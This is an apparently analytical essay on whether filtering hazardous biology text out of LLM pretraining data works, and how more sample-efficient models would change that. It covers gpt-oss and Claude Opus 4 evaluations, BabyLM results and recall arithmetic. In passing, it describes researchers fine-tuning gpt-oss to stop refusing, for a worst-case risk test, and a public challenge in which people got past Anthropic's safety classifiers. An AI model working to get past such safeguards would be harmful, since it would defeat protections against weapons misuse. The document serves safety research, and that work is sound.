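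*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes that OpenAI made to the pretraining data of gpt-oss. OpenAI removed hazardous text with filters built for GPT-4o, and it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect, OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology.

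This comparison gives some evidence about halving biology data but very little about filtering. If o4-mini's training data also went through the GPT-4o filters, any effect of those filters cancels out. The models may also differ in other ways. Halving the data should have little effect anyway. On the two exposure curves applied earlier to the beekeeping example, cutting the statements of a fact from 200 to 100 lowers accuracy from 82% to 75% on one curve and from 53% to 49% on the other. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the experiment can't establish that.

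Wallace and colleagues write that filtering brought no easy wins, but that the result may also mean nobody can make gpt-oss much more dangerous just by training it on extra biology text.

### Wei's account and O'Brien's questions

According to Wei, removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on the models' abilities in those fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results of broader filtering, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies and that it can update quickly. Wei left open whether filtering might suit other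 material, such as papers on how to control AI systems.

The first claim is compatible with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the drop was fairly small, at 2.9 percentage points.

Kyle O'Brien, whose own filtering experiments had gone well, welcomed the account but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. O'Brien asked:

- how much neighboring, legitimate knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge;
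- whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages;
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, or trained the models on such text afterwards;
- whether the tests were like textbook questions or were long tasks designed by experts;
- whether Anthropic had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones.

In O'Brien's project, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't make a similar replacement, its estimate of how much filtering harms scientific knowledge could be too high.

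O'Brien, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, also repeated its call for public studies of how the effects of filtering change with model size. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to run one but lacked the compute. In the same discussion, someone estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Cost rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $650,000. Training one filtered and one unfiltered model of that size would cost about $1.3 million, which Anthropic could afford far more easily than a nonprofit could.

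### Was Claude Opus 4 filtered?

Another participant claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the company's danger threshold, and that the model had not ended up clearly below it. The second claim is correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections.

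The first part remains unconfirmed. The system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for training data, including deduplication and classification, but doesn't mention weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) doesn't list a pretraining filter among the measures the company relies on to prevent misuse of Opus 4, which include classifiers, monitoring and rewards for people who report ways around them.

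Anthropic discloses little about its data, so it may still have used a filter. Stanford CRFM, a university center that grades AI companies on openness, gives Anthropic zero points in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* for disclosure of how and why it processes training data. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic again mentions data filtering only in general terms. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), a researcher blames such secrecy on competition and copyright concerns, and says outsiders can't tell which companies filter.

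One result in the system card is consistent with filtering. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two earlier Claude models beat them on 18, even though Opus 4 was stronger in most other ways. But Anthropic considers the grading of this test unreliable, and a one-question difference is too small to be evidence by itself.

### Did better generalization change the result?

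Some readers wondered why Anthropic had gone from an encouraging paper to a discouraging statement within months. One suggested that newer models generalize better and so can infer what the filter removed. A second objected that nobody had offered evidence for this, and a third replied that a good argument is also a kind of evidence. The second reader thought Anthropic had more likely turned to cheaper methods, arguing that Wei's remarks about tools and broad filters were mostly predictions and that Wei never explained why filtering would have become less effective.

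The critic is right about Anthropic's decision. Experiments elsewhere make the mechanism believable. For example, larger protein models got better at viral proteins even when trained on none. But no published result connects this to Anthropic's models, and Wei's stated reasons were tool use and the harm to science.

Filtering may also not have become less effective over time. The effect in the encouraging paper was already small. And if the claim about Opus 4 is true, the disappointing filter came first, because Anthropic released that model in May 2025, three months before the paper appeared.

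### Model size and breadth of the filter

Public experiments give little reason to think that model size explains the conflicting results, since Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell are probably far larger than the ones in that study, so the trend could have reversed at their size. The gpt-oss comparison can't show whether it did, because it didn't include an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Wei's results can't either, because Wei gave no model sizes.

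The breadth of the filter explains more. The table sets the four reports side by side.

| Report | What the developer removed | Compared with | Effect on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier scored as harmful | An unfiltered twin | A third of the score above chance |
| Wallace and colleagues | About half of several biology datasets, plus text caught by older filters | A different model | None visible |
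| O'Brien and colleagues | Every document with two or more listed terms | An unfiltered twin | Nearly half of the score above chance on the stricter multiple-choice test, and all of it with the options hidden |
| Wei | First a narrow set of documents, then a broader one | Not stated | Small, then mixed |

The broadest filter with a published design had the largest effect. Because its side effects were mild, O'Brien and colleagues believe that developers filter too little more often than too much.

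Wei's warning about harm to science could still be right. O'Brien and colleagues tested for damage with exam questions, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters has little research-level biology to lose. Anthropic sells its models to working scientists, who would notice gaps that such an exam doesn't cover. A filter that looks harmless in a small model could therefore make a large one less useful to scientists.

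To address this problem, O'Brien proposes a second version for registered biologists, made by training the filtered model on the removed text. O'Brien estimates that the filtered version would be enough for more than 99% of users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered version needs its own training run, which would be prohibitively expensive for the company's largest models. O'Brien's plan needs only one full run, plus the extra training. But it wouldn't help if some knowledge is so entangled with ordinary science that no method can separate the two, a possibility Anthropic raises for both filtering and GRAM, the method with removable modules.

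### Exam questions, long tasks and search tools

Filtering should lower scores most on tests of factual recall, which both Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used. WMDP is also an indirect measure of danger. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), its creators left out the questions most directly tied to the threats that concern Anthropic, because publishing them would be risky.

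Companies deciding whether to release a model rely more on long tasks and on trials with people. Results on these also depend on planning, correcting mistakes and using software, skills that filtering out one subject barely affects. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on long biology tasks but no better on the 33 knowledge questions. So two developers could easily disagree about the same model if one judged a filter by knowledge questions and the other by long tasks.

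Developers' results may also differ because some test their models with tools. Anthropic gives its models search and research tools even in tests of knowledge, because a real user would have them. A search tool can fetch what the filter removed, so if Anthropic tested its filters this way, one would expect small effects even from a filter that kept nearly all the targeted knowledge out of the weights. Wei's post doesn't say which tests Anthropic used, but the emphasis on tools makes this one of the likelier explanations.

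### A lower score can still be too high

Researchers usually test whether a filter lowers a model's score, but a company also has to decide whether the filtered model is safe enough to release with fewer protections. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic tested how close Opus 4 was to this line by giving small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. Groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio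 was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for stricter protections.

Suppose a filter removed a third of the help that Opus 4 gave, the same proportion as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The score would fall to

$$25 + \frac{2}{3}(63 - 25) \approx 50\%,$$

or twice that of the groups with only the internet. That would be a worthwhile reduction, yet the model would still be more helpful than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged not to need the stricter protections. The ratio for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53. Progress from that model to Opus 4 therefore added about twice as much as the filter would take away. The real reduction might well be smaller, since the participants could search the web. A researcher could fairly call this filter a success, and a company hoping to avoid other safeguards could just as fairly call it inadequate.

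OpenAI used a different standard for gpt-oss, one the model could meet even if the filter didn't work. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, using web browsing and specialist biology data. It still did worse on most biology tests than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its own danger threshold. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before this training. These comparisons contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

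Anthropic also needs a filter less than a developer that publishes its weights does, because it can rely on classifiers. In a public challenge with earlier versions of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work each. Anthropic can train a new classifier against a new trick in 30 to 40 minutes, though testing and installing it takes longer. It would have to train the model again to correct a pretraining filter. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on classifiers, so for them even a filter that removes a third of the danger may be better than the alternatives.

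## What would human-like sample efficiency mean for excluding data?

A filter that misses a few documents can still keep today's models from learning what it targets, because they need many exposures to learn a fact in training. People need far fewer, so a model that learned as people do might pick up a fact about beekeeping from the one page that a beekeeping filter missed. But it would also need much less text to learn everything else, so its developer could discard every page that looked at all doubtful.

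### How much less people read

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) says a child may have encountered about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 150,000 tokens for each word the child encountered, or more than 100,000 words if a token is about three-quarters of a word. Summaries often understate this gap. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* puts it at three to four orders of magnitude, though its own figures give more than five. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to build models that need less data, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

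The estimate of how many words children encounter is rough. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites 2 to 7 million words a year, which would be 26 to 91 million by age 13.

The forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between humans and models comes from unfair comparisons. Children also see, hear and touch things, and the post estimates that this input, counted as tokens, may match or exceed a frontier model's training text. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, replied that over 99% of sensory input is probably visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as everyone else except where sight directly matters. Sensory input therefore probably explains only a little of the gap.

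Evolution gives people a limited head start too. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it concerns the brain. The genome may specify a good way of learning, but it is too small to also hold facts about beekeeping.

The post also points to the brain's size, around 150 trillion synapses, since larger models need less data to reach a given loss. A standard scaling formula predicts the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

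$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the middle term. By this formula, size can make up for a limited shortage of data but not for a shortage of any size.

The strongest objection to applying the word counts to filtering is that adults learn quickly because of what they already know. The post describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players needed under two minutes to finish the original game and over 20 to finish the disguised version.

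The word counts measure how much text a learner needs when starting from nothing. A model that reads a beekeeping page the filter missed has usually read a great deal already, so it is fairer to compare it with an educated adult reading the same page. The adult can often answer a question about the page after one reading, whereas the accuracy of Gaber and colleagues' model on invented facts rose steeply until about 300 exposures. The gap for a single fact may therefore be a factor of hundreds. It is probably smaller for large models, which learn more from each exposure, and people forget much of what they read only once.

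### What models learn from 100 million words

In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The organizers supply a corpus of conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the entries did worse than people on tests of language understanding, and barely better than guessing on tests of world knowledge. Similarly, the best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) picked the grammatical sentence 78% of the time, but the correct statement about the world only 55% of the time, where guessing would score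 50%.

Models learn grammar before facts because nearly every sentence gives them practice in grammar, while any particular fact comes up rarely. Progress in learning language from little text is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at learning a fact from the few documents a filter misses.

Comparisons with children also tend to favor the models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, note that models are usually trained on the corpus three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The models also choose between two nearly identical sentences, which is easier than judging one sentence alone, as people can. Even so, models trained on realistic text for children generally did worse than people on tests of syntax.

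The results don't show rapid progress from year to year. In the 100-million-word division of 2025, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, while the best version of the previous year's winning design, which the organizers had retrained as a baseline, scored 63.0. A large gain in 2026 came partly from better text. The model in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the multilingual division when it was submitted, 11 points above the baseline. Edman and Fraser had used a large language model, itself trained on vastly more text, to summarize and translate text for their model's small training set.

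### How fast the gap is closing

Better text also explains much of the progress in ordinary pretraining. To separate its effect from that of better models and training methods, researchers trained small models on many combinations of methods and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. At the largest compute budget they tried, better text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

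Only the factor of 3.7 could reflect a better learner. In compute-optimal training, data grows with the square root of compute, so that gain over six years corresponds to needing about 1.9 times less data. At that rate, a 300-fold improvement would take about 50 years, and a 100,000-fold improvement more than a century. This is a poor forecast because few developers were trying to save data in those years, and because new methods may help large models more than the small ones in the experiment.

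Researchers who work directly on data efficiency have made faster gains. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on only 100 million tokens. The standard approach would have needed about 12.9 times as much text to reach the same loss, and about 16 times as much to reach the same average accuracy on three sets of fairly easy questions.

This required more computation, and their best result took 960 passes over the text in total. They saved many versions of the model along the way, trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before, and then combined the predictions of the most useful ones. A simpler group of eight models achieved a tenfold gain with 256 passes in total.

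If a 12.9-fold gain applied equally to rare facts, the four missed statements in the beekeeping example would teach a model as much as about 52 do today. On the assumed curve for Gaber and colleagues' model, accuracy on the fact would rise from 48% to 70%. But Mandal and colleagues measured average loss and general knowledge, so nobody knows whether the gain extends to facts that appear in only a few documents. They also trained their models on each page many times, so their result doesn't show that a model can learn a page in one reading.

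Investors are betting on larger improvements. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Decoder reports that the company may abandon gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all language models. Core Automation, a startup founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, also wants models that need far less training data.

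### If one reading were enough

Suppose a model could learn a fact from one clear statement. A fact stated in 200 beekeeping documents would then survive any filter that missed even one of them. At 99.5% recall the filter misses one on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring that chance down to 1%, the filter would need 99.995% recall, or one miss in 20,000 documents.

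A practical project usually depends on several facts. The table assumes that one needs ten facts, that each appears in 200 different documents, and that the filter's misses are independent.

| Recall | Missed statements per fact | Chance that a given fact survives | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 98% | 84% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 26 million |

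A modest improvement in the filter could therefore still stop a very efficient learner from assembling the whole project. The calculation fails if one handbook contains all ten facts, because the learner could get them all if the filter missed that handbook. A complete handbook in such a learner's training data is more dangerous than thousands of forum threads that each mention one detail, but it should also be easier to detect than a passing remark.

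Even with human-like efficiency, a model wouldn't become an expert by reading something once. Someone who reads a technical book once remembers part of it and usually still can't do the work. To learn the material, students reread the difficult chapters, do exercises and have a teacher correct their mistakes. A beginner who has read a beekeeping manual may know that a queen emerges 16 days after the egg is laid, but fail to notice that a colony is about to swarm.

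People can also look for whatever they don't yet understand, as a reader commented under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. In ordinary pretraining, a model gets whatever text comes next and can't search for a second page that explains the one the filter missed.

### Doing without most of the text

Suppose a model learns ten times as much from every document. Its developer could keep a random tenth of the filtered corpus, and the model would learn about as much from it as today's model does from the whole corpus. That tenth would also contain only a tenth of the missed documents. The table shows the result for the four missed statements, using the same accuracy curve as before.

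| Gain in sample efficiency | Value of four missed statements, in today's statements | Accuracy if the developer keeps all the text | Share of text needed to match today's model | Average missed statements in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 48% | 100% | 4 |
| 10-fold | 40 | 67% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 100-fold | 400 | 88% | 1% | 0.04 |

If the developer keeps all the text, a 100-fold gain in sample efficiency makes the filtered model more accurate than today's unfiltered model (82%). If the developer keeps only the share in the fourth column, the remaining statements have the same effect on average as four statements do today, so the filter protects as well as it does now. Discarding the most suspicious text first, instead of at random, would make the protection stronger than it is now.

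So an equal gain on all kinds of text weakens filtering only when the developer uses it to make a more capable model rather than to train on less text. Commercial pressure favors the more capable model. A smaller corpus would also lack many rare but harmless facts. If only three documents state a fact, a random tenth of the corpus has a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

Rathi and Radford provide the first evidence on aggressive filtering, using models with up to 521 million parameters. Lowering their medical classifier's threshold, which removes more data, reduced both medical and general ability. But at large enough scale, aggressive filters gave a better combination of poor medical ability and good general ability than milder ones.

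The researchers attribute the result to the sample efficiency of large models. But training was compute-optimal, so the larger models also read more text, and the experiment can't show how much of the result sample efficiency explains. It does suggest that developers who can afford larger models can use stricter filters, at least at these small sizes.

Today's models can't make up for a very narrow corpus by rereading it. In *High Quality Many Epochs vs Lower quality fewer epoch*, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 42 billion tokens per run did better with less than one pass over a broad selection of web pages than with about 33 passes over a small, carefully chosen set of questions and answers.

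### Training only on approved text

A developer with a very sample-efficient model could go further and train it only on approved text. An ordinary filter lets through whatever it fails to recognize, such as a beekeeping thread written in everyday words, but an approved list would exclude that thread unless someone added it.

If a model needed only as many words as a child does, people could check all of them. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 100 million words in about 6,700 hours, or a little over three working years. Reading Llama 3's training text would take about 375,000 working years.

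The checkers would have to read individual pages, since approving whole sources isn't enough. The BabyLM organizers chose sources that seemed suitable for children, yet the corpus turned out to contain racist and sexualized text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found the corpus more toxic than the training text of larger models such as BERT. The organizers released a cleaned version for the 2026 challenge.

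A model trained on so little text would be of limited use today. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the BabyLM entries by giving them instructions in the prompt, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for this learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This weakness would stop a user from teaching the model beekeeping by pasting in a manual, but it would also prevent many legitimate uses.

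Developers might teach general skills with data that contains no facts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training first on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. Nobody would have to check such patterns for dangerous knowledge, though the model still needed ordinary text afterwards.

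### When the model infers instead of remembering

Shrinking the corpus protects much more against a model that remembers more of its training data than against one that infers more from it. Discarding 99% of the corpus won't stop a model from working out why bees crowd together in winter if the remaining textbooks imply the answer. Maiwald and colleagues did little harm when they removed data that would support such inferences, by filtering out the relatives of viral proteins. Removing textbooks would do more harm, because legitimate users need a model that knows what they teach.

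If a model can't infer a fact, such as the founding date of a beekeepers' association, developers can offset greater sample efficiency by keeping less text that states the fact in the training data. But a model that learned like a person would probably be better at both remembering and inferring, because people remember a new page partly by connecting it with what they already know.

Developers may limit how much text they give a sample-efficient model because of the compute needed to train it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most further gains in sample efficiency will require more computation for each example, as Mandal and colleagues' did. Reading 15 trillion tokens 960 times would take 960 times as much compute as reading them once. Even if compute budgets keep growing fourfold a year, they would take about five years to grow that much. A developer who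 needs that much compute for each page has a good reason to choose a small corpus, and strict filtering would then have little further downside.

Byrnes expects a different kind of advance, a much better algorithm that he guesses could train human-level AI from scratch on a single consumer graphics card. A developer could then train an efficient learner on the whole web, where one manual that the filter missed might be enough to teach it a dangerous subject. Other people could train such a model at home on any text they liked, and no company's filter would affect what it learned.
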